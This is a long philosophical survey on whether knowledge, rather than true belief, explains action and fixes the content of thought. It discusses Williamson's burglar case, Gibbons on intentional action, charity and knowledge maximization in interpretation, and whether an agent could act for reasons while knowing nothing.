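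Let E be a full description of what a burglar believes, how firmly he believes it, and what evidence he will come across. The example suggests that

Pr(stays all night | knows, E) = Pr(stays all night | believes truly but does not know, E)

for any E that is compatible with both. Knowledge made a difference earlier because it was a clue to E. This is still useful to anyone who has to predict what a burglar will do without knowing the details. But it's weaker than saying that knowledge has an effect of its own, which nothing else about the burglar could account for.

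In *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, McGlynn (2008) raises a related objection to Williamson's method. Williamson assumes that if a description isn't equivalent to knowledge, there must be a possible case where the difference affects what someone does. McGlynn sees no reason to grant this. Williamson himself thinks that a belief must be "safe" to be knowledge, meaning that it could not easily have been false. But a belief might be unsafe only because things could have gone differently, and it is hard to see why that would make a burglar leave early.

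Suppose, as in the fake barn case, that every house on a street seems to have a diamond in its window during the day, but all except one of the diamonds are glass. A burglar happens to see the real one and comes back at night, after the owner has hidden it. If the driver among the fake barns does not know that he is looking at a barn, this burglar does not know that there is a diamond in the house. But the fakes are all in other houses, where he won't find them, so he is as likely to search until morning as a burglar who knows. A reader of McGlynn's post replied that something else must make a belief unsafe, and that in most cases it could affect what the person does. That may well be true of most cases, but Williamson's method requires it to be true of all of them.

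Logins defends the idea that knowledge resists counter-evidence by imagining two series of burglars. Those in the first series know that there is a diamond, and those in the second have a true but unsafe belief that there is. All of them then meet the same modest evidence against it, such as an empty safe. Logins expects more of the second group to change their minds. This would be plausible if the second group had worse grounds for their belief, but Logins says that the two series are otherwise exactly alike, so it isn't clear why they should react differently to the empty safe.

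### Beliefs that last until morning

Magnus and Cohen think they can match Williamson's explanation without mentioning knowledge. They suggest that the visitor at the door takes offence because he has a true belief that will survive scrutiny. Logins objects that this could mean either a stubborn belief, which many people who know things do not have, or a belief that is secure whatever the person later finds out, which sounds like knowledge. But the burglar with the insurance list fits neither description, because his belief will survive whatever he is likely to find that night even though he isn't stubborn and doesn't know.

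Kipper (2018), in *Acting on true belief*, also offers an explanation based on belief alone. According to Logins, Kipper proposes that the burglar believes there is a diamond when he enters and goes on believing it all night. Kipper compares explanations by how closely each factor correlates with the action, that is, by how likely the action is with the factor and without it.

With the invented numbers, lasting belief does well by this measure because 90% of the burglars who keep believing stay until morning, and none of the others do. Of the burglars who have knowledge on entering the house, 81% stay, compared with 27% of those who don't. Even knowledge that lasts all night does slightly worse than lasting belief. Of the burglars who keep their knowledge, 90% stay, but 27 of the other 120 (22.5%) also stay, because they still have a belief that is true by luck.

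Kipper concedes that Williamson's explanation is better than one based on belief if only facts from before the action count. Logins replies that these are the facts that matter, because Williamson asked about the situation when the burglar entered the house. Logins also argues that, by Kipper's standard, initial beliefs would never explain an action either, since beliefs that last throughout the action always correlate with it more closely. Logins adds that a state can accompany an action without causing it, as when someone digests lunch while walking round the office.

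Digestion is not a good comparison, because the burglar's belief at two in the morning is part of what makes him open the next drawer, whereas digesting lunch doesn't make anyone take another step. But Logins is right that what made a long search likely when the burglar arrived is a different question from what kept him searching. Kipper's answer suits the second question, while knowledge can be a good answer to the first, at least for someone who doesn't know the details of the burglar's beliefs or what the house contains.

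Knowledge may help explain action without being one of its causes. Steglich-Petersen (2010), in *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation*, thinks Williamson shows that knowledge is sometimes essential to the power of an explanation, but not that it is itself a cause. The causal claim matters for Williamson's larger view that knowledge is a state of mind in its own right, but it also raises a difficulty. *A Causal Exclusion Problem for Knowledge-First Epistemology* (2025) argues that if knowledge causes our actions, our beliefs seem to play no causal role when we know things. This would not worry someone who thinks that when we know something, our knowledge and our belief are the same state.

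### Gibbons on doing things intentionally

Gibbons argues for the role of knowledge by asking what psychology should explain. Suppose Alice stops her car at a red light. Her beliefs and desires can't be the whole explanation, since with the same beliefs and desires but faulty brakes she would have rolled into the junction. Stich's supporters could say that psychology only has to explain why she pressed the pedal, or why she moved her leg, but these also depend on her surroundings, since the pedal could have been stuck or her shoe glued to the floor. Only her trying to stop the car doesn't depend on them.

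Gibbons thinks we can explain not only why people try to do things, but also why they succeed in doing them on purpose, such as stopping a car or paying their rent. For these explanations to work, the beliefs that guide people must be true. If Alice is wrong about what the pedal does, she won't stop the car, except by accident.

Gibbons uses three stories about a lottery to argue that truth is not enough either. In the first, Cindy buys a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance and wins. In the second, she believes with good reason that someone has rigged the draw for her, but she is mistaken and wins by chance. In the third, she knows that the draw is rigged for her, buys a ticket and wins. She seems to win intentionally only in the third story. In the second, she has a justified true belief that she will win if she buys a ticket, but she does not know it.

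Gibbons makes a similar point about deviant causal chains, in which someone's beliefs and desires bring about the result they want, but in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be free of the danger of holding another man on a rope, and believes that letting go would free him. This belief and desire make him so nervous that he loses his grip. They cause him to let go, but he does not let go intentionally.

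Many philosophers say that in such cases events did not go according to the person's plan. This works for Cindy's second story, since she planned to win a rigged draw. It doesn't work for Bobby, who wants to kill his uncle with a bomb. Bobby has no idea how the remote control works, so his whole plan is to press the button and blow up the house. When he presses it, a government satellite intercepts the signal and sends his uncle a warning on a frequency that happens to set off the bomb. Everything has gone according to plan, but Gibbons denies that Bobby killed his uncle intentionally. Bobby had grounds to think the button would work because the device was reliable, but he was right because of the satellite. This is a Gettier case, and Gibbons concludes that Bobby lacked the knowledge that intentional action requires.

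Someone could agree about Bobby without accepting that conclusion. Perhaps a result is intentional only if it comes about by the kind of route the person's grounds were about. Bobby's grounds were about a working remote control, so this condition would exclude the satellite without any reference to knowledge. It is uncertain whether the condition would give the right answer in every case, as with the alternatives to knowledge in the thin-ice case.

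Gibbons has another argument, which could help Williamson with the problem about E. Marcia stops her motorcycle at a red light by squeezing a lever, and Greg stops his car by pressing a pedal. Their beliefs about how to stop differ, as do the facts that make those beliefs true, so an explanation that cites the lever or the pedal applies to only one of them. But both stop because they want to avoid a ticket and know how to stop. Similarly, a full description of one burglar's beliefs and surroundings might predict what he will do better than "he knew" does, but it wouldn't apply to other burglars. This generality is a real advantage of explanations that cite knowledge. However, "they both had true beliefs about how to stop" covers Greg and Marcia equally well, so the example supports knowledge over true belief only if the cases about luck do.

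Another possible objection is that knowledge is only part of what we mean by calling an action intentional, and not one of its causes. Gibbons replies that desire is part of what we mean too. Nobody does something intentionally without being in some way in favour of doing it, yet few people conclude that desires never cause actions.

### Citing no more than makes a difference

If a car hits a woman and breaks her leg, it would be odd to say that her leg broke because a 2007 Peugeot 206 hit her, since any car would have done the same. Phillips uses this example to introduce the philosopher Stephen Yablo's test for whether an explanation is proportionate to what it explains.

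Being a 2007 Peugeot 206 is a stronger property than being a car, because whatever has the first property must have the second. A weaker property is better proportioned to an effect than a stronger one if the effect would still have happened with the weaker property but without the stronger. A property is causally relevant if it meets two conditions:

- the effect would not have happened without it;
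- it is neither too strong nor too weak for the effect.

A property is too strong to explain an effect if a weaker, equally natural property is better proportioned to the effect, and too weak if a stronger, more natural property is better proportioned. "Natural" here means roughly the opposite of arbitrary. Being a resplendent quetzal is more natural than being the national bird of Guatemala, although the same birds have both properties.

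The test answers Stich. Liz goes to Hereford because she believes that the market there has Jersey cows. Many different brain states could amount to that belief, and she would still have gone if she had been in another of them. So her belief is better proportioned to her trip than her exact brain state is, even if the belief depends partly on her surroundings.

The same test seems to count against knowledge, which is a problem for Williamson. Suppose you step on a man's toes, he knows that you did, and he steps on yours. If a child had stepped on his toes instead and he had mistakenly believed it was you, he would still have stepped on yours. Believing that you stepped on his toes is weaker than knowing it, so if belief is just as natural, knowledge is too strong to be causally relevant. Phillips points out that the man's action also makes just as much sense from his own point of view in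 either case.

The result is less clear in the burglar's case, because it depends on how he would have believed truly without knowing. If he would have relied on the tip about the bed, he would probably have left before morning, so true belief is not better proportioned to his search than knowledge is. If he would have been in the street of glass diamonds, he would have stayed all night, so true belief is better proportioned. A true belief that will last until morning may be better proportioned than knowledge in both versions, but it looks less natural because the description is made up for the purpose. Magnus and Cohen deny that such descriptions are arbitrary, since whatever will make the belief last is already there at the start. The objection is much stronger when someone acts at once, as the man with the sore toes does, because there is no time for new evidence to make a difference.

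Phillips concludes that the test makes the belief-only view the default but does not settle the matter. One of several ways he describes to resist the view is to argue that knowledge is more natural than belief. Williamson, like Hyman, suggests explaining belief in terms of knowledge, roughly as treating something as if one knew it. If that is right, belief may not be natural enough to displace knowledge under the test. But Phillips thinks it would be difficult to show that this theory of belief is correct.

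Another way is to treat rationality as a capacity to respond to facts, so that acting on a false belief is a defective use of it. But this capacity seems to have separate parts, one that forms beliefs and one that moves people to act on them, and the second can work perfectly when the first has gone wrong. Phillips also considers Johannes Roessler's view, which is close to Hornsby's, that we understand acting on beliefs only through acting on facts. Phillips thinks that to understand a mistaken person's action, we may only need to see what would be a good reason for it if the belief were true. That requires the idea of a fact that favours an action, but it doesn't obviously require the idea of someone responding to such a fact.

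### From better explanations to the global requirement

Williamson's argument gives the global requirement little support. The burglar who finds nothing under the bed and leaves at midnight also acts for a reason, and the argument depends on our understanding that reason, because we use it to predict that he will leave. But like Sam on his way to Beech Street, he still knows many other things, so he is not an example of an agent without knowledge.

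The persistence argument suggests that life would be difficult for an agent whose beliefs were never knowledge. If its true beliefs were all true by luck, it would often discover that something was wrong with them and abandon what it was doing. Observers would find its behavior hard to predict over a night, or even an hour. But each time it changed course, it might have a reason they could understand.

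Gibbons's argument goes further. If doing something intentionally requires knowing how to do it, an agent that knew nothing could try to stop a car or open a drawer but could never do either intentionally. Yet Gibbons accepts that beliefs and desires can explain attempts, and someone who tries to stop a car because the light is red is already acting for a reason. To reach the global requirement from this argument, one would also have to show that an agent must know something even to try.

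## Whether interpreting a mind means crediting it with knowledge

Someone who tries to stop a car already has beliefs and desires, so an argument that even trying requires knowledge has to start with what it takes to have them. Interpretationists answer that question by considering what it takes to make sense of a system's behaviour. If making sense of behaviour always meant crediting the system with knowledge, a system that knew nothing would have no beliefs or desires to act on.

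### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Suppose an interpreter meets Kurt, who speaks a language she has never heard. She has no dictionary or translator, and she cannot assume that he shares her culture or way of thinking. She can only watch how he behaves and what happens around him. Davidson uses "radical interpretation" to mean working out what someone believes, wants and means from this evidence alone. Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that we imagine such a case, without the usual aids, to see what any interpreter still has to assume.

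When it rains, Kurt says "Es regnet". Davidson thinks an interpreter can tell that a speaker accepts a sentence as true before knowing what it means. But Kurt accepts the sentence partly because of what he believes and partly because of what it means. The interpreter could infer that he believes it is raining if she knew that the sentence meant this, and she could infer the meaning if she knew the belief, but at the start she knows neither.

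Desires make the problem worse, because many pairs of beliefs and desires can lead to the same action. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, describes a remote ancestor of ours who walks north to an oasis and drinks. The obvious reading is that he wants water and believes there is some to the north. But his walk also fits a desire to be in the audience of *Question Time*, a British television debate, and a belief that it is being filmed to the north. His drinking fits too, if he believes that taking a drink shows he is ready to ask a question.

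Williamson has a general recipe for producing such readings. Pair each proposition P with another one, ^P, in a systematic way. Here P could be "I am in the audience" and ^P could be "I am at the oasis". Then define two new properties:

- P is true* if and only if ^P is true.
- P is good* for someone if and only if ^P is good for them.

Suppose the man wants P, which is good* for him, and has the true* belief that walking north will bring about P. He walks north. Because his belief is true*, walking north brings about ^P, so he reaches the oasis. ^P is good for him because P is good* for him. In general, someone with true* beliefs and good* desires does as well as someone with true beliefs and good desires. So natural selection alone doesn't explain why our ancestors had true beliefs and good desires rather than the starred kind, and an interpreter could not tell which kind they had from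 how they moved or whether they survived.

The *Question Time* reading is absurd, so an interpreter must be relying on something besides fit with behaviour. A principle of charity is a rule for choosing among the readings that fit. Many interpretationists think it also helps explain what makes it the case that a person has the thoughts he has. The American philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, and asked how she could work out from those facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. She has no more physical evidence to collect. The principles she needs are the ones by which the physical facts determine what he thinks.

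### Davidson's principle of charity

The phrase goes back to a 1959 paper by N. L. Wilson, who applied it only to names. In Wilson's example, Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boudica. Wilson's rule is to take the name to refer to whoever makes the most of these statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong about Boudica.

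Davidson applied the principle of charity to whole languages and minds. Ludwig distinguishes two parts of the principle, Coherence and Correspondence. Coherence requires an interpreter to find the other person largely rational. To believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer, for example, someone must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and much else. We can identify people's mistakes in reasoning only because the rest of what they think makes sense.

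Coherence alone does not rule out the *Question Time* reading. Williamson's recipe swaps propositions systematically, so the man's strange beliefs and desires can fit together as well as ordinary ones. Correspondence adds that a speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are largely true. An interpreter can use this to start interpreting Kurt's language. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining and not otherwise, and most of his beliefs about his surroundings are true, then he probably believes that it is raining and the sentence probably means that.

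Davidson argues for Correspondence on the grounds that language is by nature a means of communication, so public evidence must be enough to work out what a speaker means, and it would be enough only if Correspondence were true. Ludwig doubts that communication requires so much. It may require only that we could interpret someone who already believed much the same things about the environment as we do, and whose language could express much the same things as ours. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other in any circumstances. In practice, we can rely on other people having bodies and surroundings like ours. This explains how we understand one another, but it doesn't show that beliefs must by their nature be mostly true.

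Relying on truth to interpret people also has some odd results. Davidson once suggested that nobody had ever believed the earth was flat, because anyone so badly wrong would not be thinking about the earth. Siantonas objects that the belief was not unreasonable before people had good evidence against it, such as the different stars visible from distant places, and that Aristotle was arguing against people who held it. Richard Grandy described a guest, Paul, who arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul is looking at a man who has a martini but is not a philosopher. A philosopher with a martini is in the garden, out of sight. If we maximized truth, we would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, but he obviously means the one he can see.

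### Emanuel, Celia and Elsie

Williamson proposes that the best interpretation of a person is the one on which they know the most, rather than the one on which they have the most true beliefs. An early version of this proposal appears in Williamson (2004), *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, and his best-known example comes from his 2007 book. Emanuel wrongly thinks he can tell people's characters and life histories from their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing in front of him, and makes a long series of judgements of the form "She is so-and-so". None of them is true of Celia, but by coincidence all of them are true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. Is he thinking about Celia or Elsie?

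Suppose, using invented numbers, that Emanuel makes twenty judgements about character and history, and three based on what he can see, such as "She is standing in front of me". Suppose also that these three are true of Celia and false of Elsie.

| If "she" refers to | True judgements | False judgements | Judgements that are knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Elsie | 20 | 3 | 0 |

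A rule that maximizes true belief interprets Emanuel's judgements as being about Elsie. But if they were about her, the twenty true ones would be true only by luck, and he would know nothing about her. He knows three things about Celia, so a rule that maximizes knowledge picks Celia, which is clearly the right answer.

Williamson accepts that Celia's effect on Emanuel's eyes helps explain why he is thinking about her, but thinks we still need to know which causal connections matter and why. Siantonas imagines a version in which the unseen woman is a nurse who once assisted at plastic surgery on Celia's face. The nurse would then be among the causes of Emanuel's guesses, but they still wouldn't be about her. People can also think about numbers, which do not seem to cause anything. Williamson's explanation is roughly that a causal connection enables someone to think about an object if and only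 if it enables them to gain knowledge about that object. Seeing Celia's face lets Emanuel learn about her but not about the nurse.

This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which we start with a belief that has a definite content and then ask whether it is knowledge. On Williamson's view, knowledge helps determine that content. We compare whole interpretations of a person by how much he would know if each were correct. Emanuel is thinking about Celia partly because he is in a position to know things about her.

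Someone who agrees with Williamson about Emanuel might draw any of three conclusions:

- What people are in a position to know is useful evidence of what they think and mean.
- Knowledge partly determines what people's thoughts are about.
- No reading of a person is correct unless it credits them with some knowledge.

The claim about evidence is hard to dispute. An interpreter who notices that Emanuel can see Celia, and that he has never come across Elsie, can work out whom he means without a theory of what gives thoughts their content. The objections to Williamson concern the claim that knowledge helps determine that content.

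### McGlynn's objections

McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, accepts that Emanuel's causal connection with Celia matters and that a rule that ignores it is wrong, but denies that the reason the connection matters is that it provides knowledge.

Williamson considers a version in which Emanuel knows Elsie, and knows that everything he is saying about Celia is true of Elsie. Interpreting his judgements as about Elsie now seems to credit him with more knowledge as well as more true beliefs. Williamson replies that Emanuel is basing his judgements on Celia's face and not on what he knows about Elsie, so they would not express that knowledge even if they were about her. McGlynn wonders whether knowledge helps explain why the judgements are about Celia. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror. Besides his usual guesses, he makes only one judgement,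 "She is standing in front of me", which is now false. His judgements don't express knowledge whether we interpret them as about Celia or Elsie, but they still seem to be about Celia.

McGlynn concedes that we may not be entitled to stipulate that Emanuel makes no other judgements, since he could presumably see the colour of Celia's hair. In another case, which avoids this problem, Jane is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only Helen is real, and she looks no more real than the others. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and judges, correctly, that she has freckles and green eyes. Jane knows that the drug will make her hallucinate, so she has good reason to distrust her eyes. She could also easily have been looking at a hallucinated figure instead. McGlynn concludes that Jane is thinking about Helen but does not know any of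 these things about her.

This is a better case than the driver among the fake barns, who has no reason to doubt what he sees. But it does not show that maximizing knowledge gives the wrong answer. If Jane's judgements would not be knowledge whoever they were about, every interpretation credits her with none, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. So something other than the knowledge Jane actually has must determine that her thoughts are about Helen.

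A defender could answer that we should interpret Jane's life as a whole, not a single episode. On most days, she looks at people and learns about them, and a rule for "she" that makes sense of those days might also make the word refer to Helen in the cubicle. McGlynn considers this an important reply but points out that it applies just as much to Emanuel. His case can't do much to support Williamson's principle if single cases can't count against it.

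Williamson has another option, developed in response to an example by M. G. F. Martin. In Siantonas's version, Lucy looks at two identical pink sweets and thinks of the one on the left, "That's pink." She would know this whichever sweet she was thinking about, so counting her knowledge cannot settle which one it is. Williamson suggests that her thought has a causal connection with the left-hand sweet that could give her knowledge of it in particular, even if she never gains any. Similarly, Jane's connection with Helen could have given her knowledge in other circumstances. McGlynn can't think of a counterexample to this weaker principle, but doubts that it is much of a victory for Williamson. It does not imply that people's beliefs are usually knowledge, or even usually true.

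Siantonas defends a similar theory, on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which they are best disposed to know. For example, someone who checks the timetable boards at a station will tend to know more about the trains than someone who listens in on the staff, even if the boards are sometimes wrong. The theory depends on how good a person's habits are for gaining knowledge, not on how much knowledge those habits produce on a given occasion. Siantonas argues that this handles the cases that cause trouble for Williamson, although Jane, who trusts her eyes despite knowing about the drug, is not an ideal example of good habits.

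McGlynn also worries that Williamson's principle would rule out too much error. Williamson hopes to show that beliefs generally tend to be true, which would help answer sceptics who think our ordinary judgements might be mostly mistaken. But people in the past may well have had mostly false beliefs about religion or science, and the nature of belief shouldn't rule that out. Williamson also requires that words and thoughts refer to things in a fairly natural way, which he uses to explain why we should not interpret Stone Age people as knowing about quantum mechanics. McGlynn points out that this requirement doesn't guarantee that we can interpret them as believing the false theories they actually held.

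### Alfred and the polygons

Williamson is an externalist about content, like those who hold that Jerry and Gerry have different beliefs, and he thinks that what a person believes depends partly on how other people use words. *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* contains an example meant to show that this view conflicts with maximizing knowledge. Alfred is a mathematician who uses "polygon" for any closed, flat figure with straight sides, as everyone around him once did. Other people gradually come to use it only for figures with at least five sides, but Alfred doesn't notice and still says "Triangles are polygons."

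Externalists would say that, after enough time, Alfred's word has the new meaning and his belief is false. But if we interpreted him as using the old meaning, he would know that triangles are polygons, and he might know much else that he otherwise would not. If so, maximizing his knowledge means keeping the old meaning.

The old meaning would also make some of Alfred's beliefs false, such as his belief that other people call triangles polygons. But he may have many more beliefs about shapes than about how people talk, so he could still know more overall. His beliefs about shapes also don't have to rest on a false belief about the word, because people usually reason about things, not the words for them.

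Counting the knowledge of everyone who uses the word might help, since Williamson thinks that a word gets its meaning from its use across a whole community. If "polygon" must mean the same for everybody, the many people who know things about polygons in the new sense could outweigh Alfred. *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* replies that the community would know even more if we gave Alfred's word its own meaning. To block this reply, Williamson would have to say that speakers share a meaning even when separate meanings would give them more knowledge. That is plausible, but it adds a constraint on interpretation. Alfred's case is therefore good evidence that knowledge is not the only thing that determines content, though it is compatible with crediting people with as much knowledge as possible when other things are equal.

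### Mistaking Smith for Jones

In *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, Al-Khalfa (2025) takes what people know as given and asks whether maximizing the knowledge their sentences express would give names the right referents. In one test case, adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a man gets to know Jones, a butcher, at a market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones, and accepts the sentence "Jones is raking leaves". Al-Khalfa holds that "Jones" still refers to Jones, so the sentence is false if Jones is asleep.

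The difficulty is that the speaker now has two sentences for each thing he learns about Smith, such as "This guy is raking leaves" and "Jones is raking leaves". If "Jones" referred to Smith, both would express knowledge. Al-Khalfa compares the two candidate referents in a small model with eight sentences, then in larger ones. Each candidate's score depends on whether we count every sentence that expresses knowledge or count each known fact once.

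| Situation | What we count | Score if "Jones" refers to Jones | Score if "Jones" refers to Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker sees Smith raking leaves | Sentences | 4 | 6 |
| | Known facts | 4 | 2 |
| He also learns three more facts about Smith | Sentences | 7 | 12 |
| | Known facts | 7 | 5 |
| He also has another phrase for Jones | Sentences | 11 | 14 |
| | Known facts | 7 | 7 |

Counting sentences gives the wrong referent in all three situations, while counting known facts gives the right one unless the speaker has another way to refer to Jones, such as "that guy", meaning the man from the market. He can then express everything he knows about Jones without using the name, so changing what the name refers to doesn't change the count.

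Al-Khalfa argues that counting across a community doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 30 out of 100 speakers mistake Smith for Jones, and each of them learns 100 simple facts about Smith in a day. They will have 3,000 simple sentences that express this knowledge if "Jones" refers to Jones, but 6,000 if it refers to Smith. If all 100 speakers also know ten facts about Jones, the total for the correct referent rises only to 4,000. By this method of counting, a confused minority could change the meaning of a name in a day.

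The same problems arise if we count true beliefs, so they give us no reason to return to Davidson's principle. They also do not directly refute what Williamson says about Emanuel's thoughts, because Al-Khalfa assumes that we already know what the speaker's thoughts are about. Al-Khalfa doubts that working out thoughts and meanings together would help. Two readings could credit the speaker with the same knowledge and differ only about the name, so the amount he knows could not decide between them. This is a strong objection to the idea that maximizing knowledge determines what every word means. Knowledge could still help to determine what someone is thinking about, and Williamson at least offers an explanation of why seeing Celia matters and the nurse's part in the surgery does not. McGlynn admits that interpretationists who reject Williamson's explanation need another one.

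### When the most knowledge is none

Even if the correct reading of a person is always the one on which they know the most, they may still know nothing, just as the highest mark in an exam can be zero. If something had beliefs but had never been in a better position to know things than Jane is in her cubicle, it might have no knowledge on any reading, and other facts would have to determine what it thought. We would need a further premise to rule this out, namely that anything with beliefs knows at least some of what it believes.

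Williamson thinks our ancestors had some primitive knowledge as soon as they had some primitive beliefs. This is plausible for animals that have to find food and water, but less clearly true of every possible believer. The weaker versions of his view don't require every believer to know something. A person can be well disposed to gain knowledge of something, or have a connection with it that could provide knowledge, and still know nothing about it. Siantonas argues that even a brain in a vat, fed false experiences, would have plenty of beliefs about an external world, many of them mistaken.

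Ludwig's discussion of rationality suggests another way to argue that every believer knows something. Ludwig says that having the concept of red requires knowing that red is a colour, and that no surface seen from one position can be two different colours at once. Even someone who was wrong about everything nearby could know these things, because they aren't facts about one's surroundings. If every concept requires some knowledge of this kind, nobody can have beliefs without knowing something, whether or not interpreters should maximize knowledge. But the reason to think concepts require such general beliefs is that a belief about a gun or a colour needs the right connections to other beliefs, and it isn't obvious that those other beliefs have to be knowledge.

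## Whether an agent could act for reasons and know nothing

According to the global requirement, a system that knew nothing could not act for reasons at all. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Anything that acts for reasons acts on beliefs.
2. Anything that acts on beliefs has some contact with facts.
3. Contact of that kind is knowledge.
4. So anything that acts for reasons knows something.

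The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 seems true of people and animals. Chris, who waits outside his hotel without believing that Larry will come, may be acting on something he doesn't believe, but he has plenty of other beliefs that guide him. An agent that had degrees of confidence but no beliefs at all would be a more serious exception.

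The phrase "contact with facts" in premise 2 is vague. Philosophers who might support the argument could take it to mean acting on facts, whatever makes a thought be about one thing rather than another, or an agent's awareness of what it is doing. The argument works only if premises 2 and 3 are both true on the same reading.

### Acting on a mistake

Hornsby describes Maja, who has read a notice about a lost pet rabbit and wants to return the rabbit. In the good case, she sees a rabbit and runs towards it. In the bad case, she hallucinates a rabbit and runs the same way. "She believes there is a rabbit there" explains both runs, but Hornsby thinks this explanation depends on our grasp of the good case. A belief gives someone a reason only because, from her point of view, there would be a real reason if the belief were true. We can make sense of Maja when she hallucinates because we know what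 it is for a rabbit to be in plain view, which is how things seem to her. Hornsby concludes that explanations citing beliefs and explanations citing facts "must stand or fall together".

Even if this is right, it concerns what an explainer has to understand. It doesn't follow that every agent who acts on mistaken beliefs also acts on facts. Understanding what a forged banknote is requires knowing about genuine ones, but a forger may never have printed a genuine one. Suppose another Maja has hallucinated all her life. When she runs after a rabbit that isn't there, we can understand her by comparing her with the Maja who sees one, even though she has never seen anything herself.

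A defender of the requirement might instead compare acting on a false belief to misreading a word. Someone who misreads a word must be able to read, because misreading is a failed use of that ability. If acting on a false belief is likewise a failed use of the ability to act on facts, the lifelong hallucinator must have that ability. This argument seems better, but its conclusion is weaker. The hallucinator would have to be able to act on facts but might never have done so, just as a woman may be able to read even if every page she has seen since she learned was smudged. The conclusion also concerns knowledge only if acting on a fact requires knowing it, and Edmund's case among the impostors left that in doubt.

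### What makes a thought about rabbits

Maja's belief has to be about rabbits before she can act on it, and many philosophers think that something outside her head makes it about rabbits. In 1981 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that people can think about a kind of thing only if they have the right causal connection to it. Defenders of teleosemantics appeal instead to evolution, and say that a state in an animal's brain represents predators, for instance, if states like it helped the animal's ancestors survive by representing predators.

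Either theory would make premise 2 true, but neither gives much support to premise 3. A rabbit can cause someone to have an experience from which she learns nothing, and her ancestors' interactions with the world are not her own knowledge. Williamson's proposal to interpret people as knowing as much as possible does involve knowledge, but there might be agents that could not know anything, even when interpreted this way.

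### Carbon copies and base hits

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe held that people have knowledge of their own intentional actions that does not come from observing themselves. She called it practical knowledge. If you ask a woman why she is tapping her foot and she answers that she hadn't noticed, she wasn't tapping it intentionally. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, formulates the resulting thesis as the claim that, necessarily, an agent is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it.

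This would be a short argument for the global requirement. Anything that acts for a reason does something intentionally, so it would know at least what it was doing. Even Maja, who is hallucinating, knows that she is running. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of content, or on the claim that acting on a fact requires knowing it.

Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson says, the man is making ten copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor confidently believes that he is.

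Two defenders of Anscombe, Michael Thompson and Will Small, reply that the story is incomplete. Perhaps the man will check the stack when he has finished, remove the good copies and write again on what is left. Then, they say, he does know that he is making ten copies, just as someone who has taken a wrong turn can still know that she is driving to a friend's house. Making copies is a process, and he can be in the middle of it even if the first attempt falls short. If he has only one try, Thompson and Small accept that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they say he isn't making them intentionally either, because his success would be like winning a lottery.

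Kirley rejects the comparison with a lottery, arguing that it confuses surprising success with success by fluke. In a game where you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up, you have a five in six chance of winning. Winning is no surprise, but you do not win intentionally. A nervous dancer may be astonished to get through a hard move at a recital, but she performs it intentionally because she knows how to do it. The man with one try at his copies is more like the dancer.

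Davidson's example is still a little odd, and Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, offer a better one from baseball. In 2003 Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36% of his official at-bats, while the league average was .263. His hits came from years of practice and fine control of his body, and it is hard to deny that he got many of them intentionally. But a player who fails nearly two times in three does not know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit. Shepherd and Carter explain this by saying that intentional action is compatible with a good deal of failure in similar circumstances, while knowledge isn't. They think intentional action without knowledge is common in ordinary life, as when someone who often spills the yolk cracks an egg cleanly.

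These cases refute Anscombe's thesis as Kirley states it, but the global requirement is much weaker. The man with the carbon paper knows that he is writing, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat. It could still be true that anyone who acts intentionally knows *something* about what they are doing, or at least about what they are trying to do.

There are two reasons to doubt that acting for a reason guarantees even practical knowledge. First, a dog that runs to the door because it hears its owner's key may have no thoughts about its own actions. If it has none but still acts for a reason, then an agent can act for a reason without practical knowledge. The dog is not a counterexample to the global requirement, because it presumably knows that its owner is at the door.

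The other reason comes from an argument by Juan Piñeros Glasscock, which Shepherd and Carter report. Sisyphus is washing a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier, until he is only moving the dirt around. Just before that point he is still cleaning the floor, but he is too close to it to know that he is. A similar argument seems to apply to trying, since someone can give up a task so gradually that there is a moment when she is still trying but can't tell that she is. Such cases are rare, and an agent who is plainly trying to do something will usually know it. But this is weaker than the global requirement that every agent must have some knowledge.

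### Brains in vats

Suppose a scientist removed Maja's brain while she slept last night, put it in a vat that keeps it alive, and wired it to a computer that stimulates it as her senses would. This morning she seems to see a rabbit on the lawn and tries to run after it. She doesn't know that there is a rabbit, or that she is running, because neither is true. But she still knows that rabbits eat grass, along with most of what she learned at school. If she tries to phone her sister because it is her sister's birthday, she is acting on a fact she knows, even though no phone rings. Her case is like Sam's, but on a larger scale.

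A brain that has always been in a vat has no such store of knowledge. Siantonas distinguishes three views of what it believes:

- It has beliefs about chairs and swans much like ours, nearly all of them false.
- Its thoughts are about its own experiences, and many of them are true.
- It has no system of beliefs comparable to ours.

If the brain's thoughts are about its own experiences, it knows a good deal about them. If it has no beliefs, it does not act on any. Only the view that it has mostly false beliefs about the outside world creates a problem for the global requirement. Siantonas finds this view the most natural. The brain is very like ours and presumably thinks that it has beliefs about the outside world, so if it had none, it would be enormously wrong about its own mind.

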